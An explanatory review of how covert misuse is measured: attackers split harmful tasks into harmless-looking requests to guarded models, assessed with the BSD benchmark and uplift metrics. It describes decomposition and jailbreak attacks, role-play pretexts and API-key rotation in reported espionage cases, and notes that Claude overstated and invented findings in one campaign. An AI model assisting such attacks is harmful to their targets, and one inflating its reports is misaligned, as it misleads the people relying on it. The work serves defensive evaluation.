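# Measuring whether AI safeguards block dangerous help that is spread over many requests

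## Misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests

Large language models can help with chemistry, biology and computer security, and some people who want that help intend harm. The companies that run the most capable models therefore use safeguards to keep the models from assisting with serious harm, or to catch people who try to get such help. Evaluators have mostly tested these safeguards by sending a model an openly dangerous request and recording whether it refuses.

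A person with a dangerous goal can hide it by asking for the pieces one at a time, in separate conversations, and putting the answers together somewhere else. This is covert misuse, the use of a model for a harmful goal through requests that do not reveal the goal. A model that refuses every openly dangerous request in a test can still greatly help someone who works this way.

### What a safeguard has to go on

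The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. Whether the model refuses depends on the current conversation, which normally includes nothing from earlier ones. A question that would look alarming beside the user's questions from the day before can therefore look harmless.

Many companies add classifiers, which are separate models that score text for danger. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier scores the answer before the user receives it. Output classifiers can stop a dangerous answer however cleverly the user phrased the question, but they can't stop misuse in which no single answer contains anything forbidden. Several of the experiments below use Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta publishes.

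In account monitoring, the company links the requests that one customer makes over days or weeks and looks for a pattern in them. The linked record still does not include what the customer asks another company's model, what they run on their own computer, or what they do under a second account in another name.

### The attacker and the defender

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it is meant to stop. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals and resources and the defender's options. The paper also introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a pipeline for producing test questions and running attacks against defences.

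The attacker in BSD wants to complete a harmful task without being refused or detected. They run a weak model on their own computer. This model does whatever they ask but lacks the knowledge or skill for the hard parts. They can also use a strong, guarded model over the internet. The strong model could do the hard parts but refuses harmful requests made directly.

The defender is the company that runs the strong model. It aims to block the attacker while leaving ordinary customers alone. Besides the usual safeguards, it has access to all the requests and responses under each account. This access allows a stateful defence, which is a safeguard that judges a user's requests together, across separate conversations.

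The weak model is usually an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers often give these models refusal training too, but anyone who downloads one can remove it with a modest amount of further training, so the threat model treats it as absent. Brown and colleagues justify the word "weak" with a 2024 estimate that open-weight models had historically trailed the leading proprietary ones by at least six months, though they concede that the gap is closing. If it closed altogether, the attacker would have much less reason to use the guarded model, although faster hardware or better tools might still make it worthwhile.

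Unlike attackers, evaluators have a helpful-only model, a version of a strong model that its developer has not trained to refuse. They can use it to see what is possible without safeguards, including whether a test task is feasible. If the helpful-only model gets a question wrong, the evaluator learns little about the safeguard from a failed attack on the guarded version.

BSD's weakest assumption is probably that the company can trace all of an attacker's requests to one stable identity. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined person could rotate accounts, but reply that doing so costs money and takes effort, and may itself produce suspicious patterns. That is reasonable, but some attackers have found a cheaper way, as one of the cases below shows.

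### Decomposition

BSD mainly studies decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and combines the answers outside the guarded model. The attacker uses a weak model W to turn the harmful task X into smaller requests x₁, …, xₙ, then sends each request to the strong guarded model S and collects the answers, yᵢ = S(xᵢ). Finally, the attacker gives the answers back to W, which combines them into a result Y.

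The attack succeeds if Y completes X, but it is interesting only if three other conditions hold. S must refuse X when asked for it directly, because otherwise the attacker could simply ask. W must fail at X on its own, because otherwise S has contributed nothing. And no single yᵢ can complete X, so there is no one answer that the company would obviously have wanted to withhold.

A harmless case has the same structure. A hotel is hosting a private conference and will not release the guest list. Someone calls the restaurant and asks whether the group needs a vegan menu. Later they ask the front desk whether late check-in suits people on the evening flight from Oslo, and the events office which languages the interpreters cover. Every clerk gives a proper answer. The caller uses the answers to cross names off a public directory of people in the field until only a few are left.

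Nobody at the hotel broke the rule about the guest list. A manager who reviewed the calls one by one would find nothing wrong, but might notice a problem after seeing all the calls from that number together. The caller also needed the directory to make use of the answers, though a good enough directory would have made the calls unnecessary.

### Two papers from 2024

Data privacy researchers faced this problem long before it became a concern for language models. Data holders used to remove names from a dataset and consider the people in it anonymous, until others showed that an unusual combination of attributes, together with outside information, could identify a person. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) applied this lesson to AI safety in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Most work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a guarded model produce something it would otherwise refuse,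 judges success by whether the model produced the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues instead described an "inferential adversary", who wants to know something and does not care whether any particular answer was forbidden.

Their measure compares the adversary before and after. They take a multiple-choice question whose correct answer the adversary should not learn, and read off the probability that the adversary's own model gives to that answer, first without help and then with the guarded model's replies to hand. The leakage is

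leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) ).

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence grew. The factor in front is needed because growth alone can mislead. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the adversary confident of the answer. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

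The experiment used questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice set that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers kept biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to screen the guarded model's inputs and outputs. Decomposition extracted more information on average than PAIR, an established automated jailbreaking method, in all four comparisons, and significantly more in three of them. It also triggered the filters less often.

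The theoretical half of the paper is even less encouraging for defenders. If a company could guarantee that no single answer leaks more than a small amount ε, the guarantee over k separate conversations would weaken to roughly kε, plus a term for how the answers relate to one another. To keep the total low, the company has to be stricter with each answer, for instance by randomly withholding some, and honest users lose those answers too. Glukhov and colleagues prove a trade-off of this sort for any mechanism that bounds leakage in their sense. But the bound has to hold in the worst case, so a company that can settle for catching most attackers is in a somewhat better position than the theorem implies.

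Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks have a part that is hard but innocent and a part that is malicious but easy. An attacker can give the hard part to a strong, guarded model and the malicious part to a weak one. The attacker doesn't have to trick the strong model, so even one that behaves perfectly can contribute to harm without producing a harmful output. Jones and colleagues concluded that developers should test models in combination and keep testing after release, since every new model creates new combinations.

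They tested this on four kinds of task: insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images, and political messages aimed at simulated users. The best-known result is from the insecure-code task, where Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Splitting the task but giving every piece to the same model did not help much, which suggests that the improvement came from combining the models rather than from splitting the task.

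In the same experiment, Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%. Claude 3 Opus was the guarded model in all three cases, but its apparent contribution ranged from 6 to about 40 percentage points, depending on which model the attacker started with. The exact figures call for some caution because a language model wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results.

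Brown and colleagues think both papers lack a basic element, tasks that guarded models refuse. They report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. An attacker has no reason to disguise a question that the model will answer anyway, and they found that splitting WMDP questions produced less accurate answers than asking them directly. They also say that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the Jones paper's example tasks, and that the paper includes no comparison with established jailbreaks.

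The criticism is right about the benchmarks today, but a little harsh on the original experiments. Jones and colleagues checked for refusals, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus declined at least 96% of the hacking-script requests. Glukhov and colleagues chose questions that their filter flagged, so their experiment did include a safeguard, although it was the filter rather than the model's own refusal. Whether a request is refused depends on both the task and the model, and a company's next model may answer requests that its previous one refused. A test set that could measure safeguards in early 2024 may therefore no longer measure them a year later.

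### What companies have seen

This kind of misuse could be possible in a laboratory but rare outside it. Brown and colleagues give two real-world examples from early 2025. In January, a man set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to press reports, he had asked ChatGPT for separate pieces of information, not for instructions to build a bomb. In the second example, a fraud, applicants used language models at each step of getting a remote job under a false identity. Both examples show people asking for help in parts, but it is much less clear that the help made a difference. One of the reported Las Vegas questions was about a point of state law that a web search would have settled.

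*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a larger case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, detected an operation by a group it named GTG-1002. The group had built a framework that broke intrusions into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic wrote that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts as it identified them over the ten days after it detected the operation.

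Anthropic could observe the requests, their timing and Claude's output directly. It attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and it estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its suggestion that other companies' models could be misused in the same way is an extrapolation, since Anthropic can see only how Claude is used. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results, and a count of completed tasks would exaggerate what they gained.

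GTG-1002 is also not a pure example of decomposition. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so splitting up the work was apparently not enough. Claude also did both the hard parts and the malicious parts, whereas the attacker in BSD would use a weak model for the malicious parts. The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which is some evidence that patterns over time can reveal misuse that isn't visible in single requests.

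Later reports describe other groups working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent split the work among many others running in parallel. However, people divide work for speed as well as concealment, and Anthropic's account of this group is mostly about speed and scale.

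GTG-50029 is more directly relevant to the threat model. A single French-speaking activist ran a campaign against European political organisations using stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model. The activist rotated the keys, so that the traffic blended with that of their rightful owners. A defence that reads everything under one account would have found only some of the attacker's requests, mixed with those of an innocent company. Some of the influence operations in the same report also rotated accounts.

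These cases are little evidence of how common the practice is, since Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts with enough detail to study and could not include users it failed to catch. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 24 cyber campaigns from several companies' reports that had probably involved language models. In 13 of them, someone had directly observed the attacker using a model. In 5, the use was inferred or appeared only in malware that nobody had seen deployed, and in the remaining 6 it was unconfirmed. These counts cover any use of a model, whether or not the attacker split a task to hide its purpose.

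The threat reports also use the wrong baseline for judging safeguards. Anthropic tries to judge how much more harm an actor did with AI than they would have done without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. But an attacker whom Anthropic shuts out does not go back to working without AI. They can download a weak open-weight model the same afternoon, as the attacker in BSD has already done, and could presumably have used it for some of what they did with Claude. Misuse uplift instead measures how much more an attacker can do with both the weak model and the guarded model than with the weak model alone.

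## Misuse uplift and how to calculate it

To calculate misuse uplift, an evaluator runs the same harmful tasks with and without the guarded model. Brown and colleagues write the difference as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

T is the set of test tasks, and the misuse rate r is the share of those tasks that an attacker completes correctly. r_attack is the rate when the attacker uses the strong guarded model in a particular way, such as asking it directly, jailbreaking it or splitting up the task. r_weak is the rate when the attacker gives the tasks directly to the weak model. The uplift Δ is r_attack − r_weak, in percentage points. If an attacker completes 30 of 100 tasks with the weak model alone and 45 with both models, the uplift is 15 points.

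Capability is what a model can do without safeguards. A highly capable model gives no uplift if the attacker's own model can already do the same tasks, or if the safeguards stop every attempt. Attack success rate is closer to r_attack alone, often with a looser test of output quality. An attack that succeeds on 80% of tasks gives an uplift of 5 percentage points if the attacker's own model completes 75% of them.

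Harm depends on much more than correct answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an AI system's capability as value-neutral, and risky only because of what someone intends and does with it. An uplift of 15 points therefore does not mean that an attack is 15 points more likely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates risk separately, first estimating the risk in a scenario without language models from historical rates, past incidents and expert opinion, and then estimating how much the models add. An uplift score could inform one of those estimates.

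Researchers also use the word "uplift" in other senses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means changes between model versions. BSD has no human participants, and a model plays the attacker in both conditions, so BSD's uplift is a difference between two ways of combining models.

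### The GPT-5 result

Brown and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on fifty biology questions, each with four answer options. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and each attack could call GPT-5 up to twelve times per question. They describe the weak model's performance as near random guessing, so the last column below subtracts the 25% expected from guessing.

| Way of using GPT-5 | Misuse rate | Rate minus 25%, in points |
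|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | −23.7 |
| Single-turn jailbreaks (three methods) | 1.3% to 18.7% | −23.7 to −6.3 |
| Multi-turn jailbreak | 13.0% | −12.0 |
| Decomposition, earlier version | 45.3% | +20.3 |
| Decomposition, strongest version | 50.6% | +25.6 |

The strongest decomposition attack therefore gave an uplift of about 26 points. Subtracting the direct-request score instead would give 49 points, but that difference compares two ways of using GPT-5. It shows how far splitting up the questions got around the refusals, but is a poor measure of what GPT-5 added to the attacker's own resources.

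The 26-point figure may slightly overstate the uplift, because the attack spends several steps on each question and the weak model might also do better with extra steps. Brown and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B carry out the whole procedure alone, writing the smaller questions, answering them and combining the answers. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on how many parts the question was split into. The uplift over that baseline is 17 to 23 points.

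The attacker's score of 50.6% is about what a person would get by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Knowing a share k of the answers gives an expected score of k + 0.25(1 − k), which equals 0.506 when k ≈ 0.34.

### Scores below chance

GPT-5 scored only 1.3% on direct requests because it answered only about 1% of the questions, and refusals earn no credit. A model that knew no biology and picked options at random would score about 25%. To score 1.3% while answering every question, a model would have to recognise the correct options and avoid them.

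An attacker who meets a refusal can still guess, or ask the weak model. If q is the share of questions that the strong model refuses, and the weak model does as well on those questions as on the rest, the attacker's rate becomes

r_fallback = r_attack + q × r_weak.

For direct requests to GPT-5, this is 1.3% + 0.99 × 25%, or about 26%. The uplift is then about 1 point instead of −24, because an attacker can still guess after a refusal.

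The correction could matter more for the jailbreaks. The best one scored 18.7%, also below chance. If every miss was a refusal, guessing on those questions would raise the score to 39%, an uplift of 14 points. If every miss was a wrong answer, the attacker would have done better without GPT-5. The raw score is the same in both cases, so evaluators should report refusals separately or let the attacker fall back on the weak model. Decomposition attacks already include this fallback, because the weak model gives the final answer no matter how little help it has received.

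Guessing achieves almost nothing on open-ended tasks, so there is no 25% floor that would reveal the problem. A guarded model that scores below the weak model is still a warning sign, because the attacker could have used the weak model's answers.

### The share of uplift that a safeguard blocks

The remaining uplift does not show how much the safeguards stopped. For that, an evaluator also needs r_unguarded, the misuse rate for the same strong model without its safeguards. The evaluator can usually measure this rate on a helpful-only version of the model.

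The uplift available from the unguarded model is r_unguarded − r_weak. The attacker who has to deal with the safeguards obtains r_attack − r_weak. Dividing the uplift obtained by the uplift available gives the share that gets through, and the rest is the share blocked:

share blocked = 1 − (r_attack − r_weak) / (r_unguarded − r_weak).

In an invented example, the weak model completes 25% of the tasks, the unguarded model 85%, and the guarded model under attack 50%. The available uplift is 60 percentage points, and the attacker obtains 25 of them, or about 42%. The safeguards therefore block about 58% of the uplift.

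If the unguarded model could complete only 55% of the tasks, the same 25 points of remaining uplift would mean the safeguards blocked only 17% of the uplift. The attacker would be equally well off in both cases. The share blocked is useful to a company checking how well its safeguards work, but the remaining points matter more to anyone deciding whether to release the model, because a safeguard that blocks 60% of a 70-point uplift still leaves 28 points.

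BSD's results for GPT-5 do not include an unguarded version, so they don't show how much its safeguards blocked. With a weak model at 25%, the share blocked would be about 61% if the unguarded rate were 90%, and 27% if it were 60%.

Brown and colleagues did use an upper reference in a smaller experiment with 126 easier biology questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to remove its refusals, and compared it with the ordinary version under attack. Decomposition reached 84% against the ordinary version, or 87% when combined with a jailbreak. Only the version without refusals scored higher. Even if that version had answered everything correctly and the weak model had only guessed, the refusals would have blocked about 17% of the available uplift.

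The ratio becomes unstable when the weak and unguarded models have similar scores. Suppose that on fifty questions the weak model gets 15 right, the unguarded model 18, and the guarded model under attack 17. The share blocked is 33%. One more correct answer under attack would change it to 0%, and one fewer to 67%. With the earlier example's 60-point gap, one question in fifty would move the result by only about 3 points. If the unguarded model does no better than the weak one, there is no uplift to block, so the ratio has no useful meaning.

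Unequal effort can also distort the share blocked. An attack that uses twelve calls on a question might score higher than an unguarded model that gets only one, and the share blocked would then be negative. The simplest precaution is to allow similar effort in each condition and publish all three rates beside the ratio.

### Choosing the baseline

Policy researchers use a related idea, marginal risk, when they discuss whether companies should release open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond the risk from closed models or existing technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk in most cases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes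 much the same criticism of current evaluations.

The choice of baseline can change the result even when the safeguard stays the same. The table below uses the earlier invented example, in which the unguarded model scores 85% and the guarded model scores 50% under attack. The baseline scores are also invented.

| What the attacker has otherwise | Baseline score | Uplift, in points | Share blocked |
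|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, only guessing | 25% | 25 | 58% |
| Web search | 40% | 10 | 78% |
| A newer open-weight model | 48% | 2 | 95% |

As the baseline improves, the uplift falls and the safeguard appears to work better. The safeguard keeps the attacker 35 points below the unguarded model in every row, but those 35 points are a growing share of the available uplift. A company could therefore report blocking a larger share of the uplift after a competitor released a better open-weight model, even if its own safeguard had not changed.

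The table holds the attack's score at 50%, but a better weak model would probably also make better use of the guarded model's answers. In BSD, the uplift from GPT-5 ranged from 0 to 37 points as Brown and colleagues changed the attacker's own model. The 37-point uplift came from a model that refused some questions itself, which made r_weak too low and inflated the uplift.

An unaided person is the natural baseline for testing whether AI helps at all, but the result depends heavily on who that person is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds that do not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as an imperfect substitute for a non-expert, which avoids the expense of a human trial.

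Web search was once a fairly clear baseline for what people could do without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, points out that it no longer is. Search engines increasingly include AI, and people assigned to work without it may use a chatbot after hours. Either would raise the baseline and make a new model seem less helpful.

For covert misuse, the most relevant baseline is the best weak model the attacker could obtain, plus their other resources, including web search. Those other resources should be the same in both conditions. Otherwise, the difference will partly measure the value of a search engine or better software.

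But this baseline rises over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in marginal risk add up to a large one. If each of five new models added 4 points to what anyone could do, every developer could truthfully report a small effect while the total rose by 20 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers do not share a baseline. Developers of open models can point to closed models that already have a capability, and vice versa.

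Fixing the date of the baseline prevents this drift. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the middle tier of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a novice's abilities with what they could do with "tools available in 2021". The lowest tier uses public information and search engines as its baseline. A 2021 baseline is good for tracking how much AI has increased people's abilities overall, but it also counts help that attackers can now get elsewhere as uplift from a new model. This makes it a poor basis for judging one company's safeguards, though it is worth reporting beside a current baseline.

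### The Las Vegas case

Brown and colleagues open their paper with the Las Vegas explosion, in which the attacker died and seven people were injured. The sheriff, quoted in The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025), said it was the first US incident he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. The man clearly split his request for help into parts.

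The uplift is much more doubtful. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal activities. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning* likewise describes the information as general and available from other public sources. If so, the uplift over web search was probably close to zero, and a weak model might also have answered the questions.

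OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing the help as minor, and public information can still be hard to find. ChatGPT may have saved the man some time or helped him notice what he needed to ask. But the sheriff's statement shows only that he used ChatGPT, and nobody can rerun the event without it. Uplift is a difference between rates over many tasks, so the best an evaluator could do is give similar planning questions to comparable people, some with the model and some without.

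The case is therefore weak evidence that a strong guarded model can enable an attack that would otherwise fail, which is the kind of misuse BSD was built to measure.

### Speed, tools and complementary strengths

Some attackers already have a model that can do every task, but slowly. Brown and colleagues imagine one who runs an uncensored copy of the defender's model at one token (a short piece of text) per second, while the defender's hardware produces a hundred. With unlimited time, both setups would complete the same tasks, so the measured uplift would be zero.

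A deadline can change the measured uplift. Suppose each of fifty tasks requires 36,000 tokens, which take ten hours to generate on the attacker's computer and six minutes on the defender's. In 24 hours, the attacker can complete two tasks alone or all fifty through the defender's service. If every completed answer is correct, the misuse rate rises from 4% to 100%. Evaluators should therefore report uplift for a stated amount of time and money, preferably for several.

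One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts an outcome as "net new" if it could not have been produced with existing tools at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. Under such a rule, making an old crime much cheaper can count as a new risk. Speed will matter greatly in a cyberattack that must finish before the target fixes a flaw, but perhaps very little to someone who can wait a month.

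The hundredfold gap is also larger than many attackers would face. Kapoor and colleagues note that people can run open models on cloud platforms as well as on their own computers. A fair baseline would let the attacker rent hardware within the same budget.

Better tools can provide uplift in a similar way. A company may connect its model to software, private data or a long-term memory that outsiders cannot copy. An attacker who gets past the safeguards can use these indirectly, even if their own model is just as capable. The evaluator should then test the service as customers receive it and give the weak model the best freely available tools, because testing the two models without tools would miss this uplift.

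A guarded model can also provide uplift when it scores no higher overall than the attacker's own model, because the two may have different strengths. Suppose every task has a planning step and a technical step. The attacker's model succeeds at planning 90% of the time and at the technical step 30% of the time, while the guarded model's rates are reversed. If success at one step doesn't affect success at the other, each model alone completes 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of the tasks. An attacker who plans with their own model and gets technical help from the guarded one completes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, an uplift of 54 percentage points.

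The guarded model could even be the weaker of the two. Brown and colleagues give the example of a user whose unguarded model has far more knowledge, but who turns to a guarded model because it can reason consistently for longer. Evaluators who compare only overall scores would conclude that the guarded model could not help, so they need to test the models together.

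## Building test tasks that are hard, refused and answerable

An uplift score depends on the test tasks as much as on the attack. Brown and colleagues set three criteria for the tasks in BSD: weak models should fail them, strong models with safeguards should refuse them, and helpful-only models should be able to do them. Older task sets usually meet only one or two of these criteria, and each missing criterion distorts the result in a different way.

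### What goes wrong without each criterion

When weak models can already do the tasks, the uplift will be close to zero even if a company switches off every safeguard. HarmBench, an established set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, has this problem. Brown and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, their usual weak model, completes more than 90% of HarmBench's tasks with minimal prompting. The guarded model could therefore add at most 10 percentage points.

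If guarded models answer a task when asked directly, the uplift may be large, but it comes from open help rather than covert misuse. Good attacks also become hard to tell from bad ones. OpenAI's o3-mini routinely answers BSD questions when asked directly, and all six attacks that Brown and colleagues tried on it scored between 81% and 86%. OpenAI's o3 refused more than 90% of the questions, and the same attacks scored between 33% and 69%.

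WMDP fails this second criterion. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered nearly all of its questions, because the questions were designed to cover "precursors, neighbors, and components" of hazardous information rather than the hazardous information itself. The set still suits experiments that need a model that answers everything at the start. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), for example, uses the biology questions to compare ways of making a model forget or refuse hazardous material, and measures how much of the original model's accuracy disappears.

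If even a helpful-only model fails a task, the task may be beyond current models, the question may have no right answer, or the answer key may be wrong. Each of these problems makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose 10 of 50 four-option questions have no right answer. An attacker who gets every other question right and guesses on those 10 will score about 85%, and an evaluator could easily credit the missing 15 points to the safeguards.

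Meeting all three criteria at once is difficult. Brown and colleagues also tried difficult mathematics questions and standard jailbreaking requests, but neither source produced any questions that were both hard and refused. Presumably models have no reason to refuse mathematics, and the jailbreaking requests are too easy. That left questions on truly hazardous subjects, which researchers are least willing to publish.

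### From thousands of candidates to fifty questions

The BSD pipeline has four steps. In the first, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrites a WMDP question to be more unsafe while staying on the same topic. The new question can test quite different knowledge. In one cybersecurity example, the original question was about reconnaissance (gathering information on a target), and the rewritten one was about building the means of attack.

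Several strong helpful-only models then answer each new question. The pipeline keeps a question only if they all choose the same option, and that option becomes the answer key. This step approximates the third criterion, since a strong model can probably answer a question on which all the strong models agree.

The refusal filter then gives each remaining question to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and keeps those that model refuses. Finally, the pipeline has Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, a larger open-weight model, attempt the questions, and keeps those with wrong answers in at least four out of five runs.

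The paper's main text gives 4,800 initial candidates, then counts of 4,042, 1,227 and 50, presumably the number left after each filter. If so, the agreement step removed about 16% of the questions, the refusal filter removed 70% of what was left, and the difficulty filter removed 96% of the rest, so most of the rewritten questions were apparently not very hard.

The appendix gives a different total of 7,500 candidates, generated in three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. These rounds produced 15, 26 and 16 acceptable questions, and Brown and colleagues removed the 7 most similar ones to reach 50. The paper does not explain the difference between 4,800 and 7,500. Using the higher total lowers the yield from about 1% to 0.7%, but does not change the 50 questions or any result that depends on them.

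After the first round, the researchers listed ten plausibly harmful areas of biology that it had missed, and asked GPT-4.1 for questions in those areas. The yield rose from 0.5% to 1.3%, so the second round supplied nearly half of the questions that passed. The set's mix of topics therefore reflects where the pipeline worked well, and the researchers did not choose it to match the areas where misuse would be most likely or most damaging.

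The same pipeline produced 15 cybersecurity questions. When asked directly, models refused these much less often than the biology questions, and Brown and colleagues partly attribute the smaller uplift to this. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty of the questions by changing the model used in the difficulty filter. For a set of 126 easier biology questions, Brown and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters instead of the one with seven billion.

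### Answer keys based on agreement

No biologist checks the answers in the pipeline. Checking whether models agree takes little effort, and it works well if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Fewer than 1 in 500 of the answers that all three agree on will be wrong.

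But language models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions. If the three models in the example share a false belief on 5% of the questions, they will agree on those every time, and about 9% of the agreed keys will be wrong.

The later difficulty filter can make this worse. If a question has a wrong answer key, a weak model that gives the true answer is marked as having failed, so the question looks hard and stays in. If just 12 of the 1,227 questions that reached this filter had wrong keys and six of those passed it, the share with wrong keys would rise from about 1% before the filter to 12% of the fifty questions left after it.

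An error in the answer key can also make false information count as uplift. If the guarded model gives the attacker the same wrong answer, the attacker matches the key and scores a point. Specialists could check the answers to all fifty questions by hand, which would probably improve the benchmark more than any other single change.

Requiring unanimity also removes the questions that only the best model can answer, since the others will disagree with it. Access to that model would help an attacker most on those questions, so BSD can miss some of the uplift from a model that is well ahead of its competitors.

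Experts can write the tasks instead, at much greater expense. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 542 biology prompts for testing refusals, all written by hand by 15 specialists with doctorates. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts for ordinary users and answer the other 144. But BioTIER checks only whether a response contains the substantive information the user asked for, not whether it is correct. It was not built to show whether a weak model would fail the same task or a helpful-only model would succeed, so it cannot replace BSD for measuring uplift.

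### What counts as refused

BSD's refusal filter depends on one model at one time, which matters because guarded models often refuse different things. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on the 398 prompts that should be refused, and the refusal rate ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Only 10 prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts, so a benchmark that required every model to refuse that consistently would have had to discard the other 388.

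The same model can also change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in the spring and again in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 points, GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's fell by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same. None of Gemini's refusals came from the service around the model in the first test, but nearly all did in the second, which suggests that Google had added or switched on a filter. An evaluator who uses BSD should therefore put every question directly to the target model again in the same week as the attack.

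The filter for BSD's original targets seems to have generalised fairly well to other models. It selected questions based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals, but o3 and GPT-5, which come from another company and had no part in the selection, also refused more than 90% of them. Their refusals are better evidence than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high refusal rate, which the selection guarantees.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a target in the attack experiments. Since it had already refused every question in the set, it looks stricter than it would on new questions of the same kind and can't be ranked fairly against the other models. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and then served as the strong guarded model in an experiment on splitting them up. Qwen2.5-7B helped select questions that it gets wrong and then served as the weak baseline, which tends to lower the baseline and raise the uplift. The simplest remedy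 is to build the test with one group of models and run it on another.

Refusal filters also discard harmful questions that safeguards fail to block. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models always answered questions on one theme in their highest-risk category. The specialists thought models should never help with this theme, but a pipeline like BSD's would drop these questions because models don't refuse them often enough. A safeguard could therefore score well on BSD and still have a large gap that an attacker could use just by asking. Evaluators need a separate set of expert-written prompts, such as BioTIER, to find such gaps.

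Asking GPT-4.1 to make the questions more unsafe creates another difficulty, because it may add alarming words without making the technical content more dangerous. The guarded model might then refuse because of those words, and an attack could succeed just by leaving them out. Marshall and colleagues varied the tone, framing and directness of their prompts to keep models from relying on such cues. An evaluator could check BSD for this problem by asking experts to rate the danger of the original and rewritten questions without telling them which is which.

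### How precise fifty questions can be

For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50% on fifty questions, this is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so another set of fifty from the same pipeline could easily give 43% or 57%. At the same score on the 15 cybersecurity questions, the standard error is about 13 points, and each question changes the score by nearly 7 points.

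These figures are for one attempt at each question. Brown and colleagues generally ran each attack five times. Averaging the runs reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. With five runs, the standard error for a score of 50% would be between 3 and 7 points, depending on how consistent the model is from run to run.

Brown and colleagues report narrower margins than this. In their results with larger open-weight models, most scores have a margin of 2 to 4 points. For example, one attack scored 76% with a margin of 2 points, while the formula gives 6 for a single run on fifty questions. The reported margins presumably describe how much the score varied when the researchers repeated the attack on the same questions. That is useful if only those fifty questions matter, but an evaluator usually wants to know how the attack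 would do on similar tasks.

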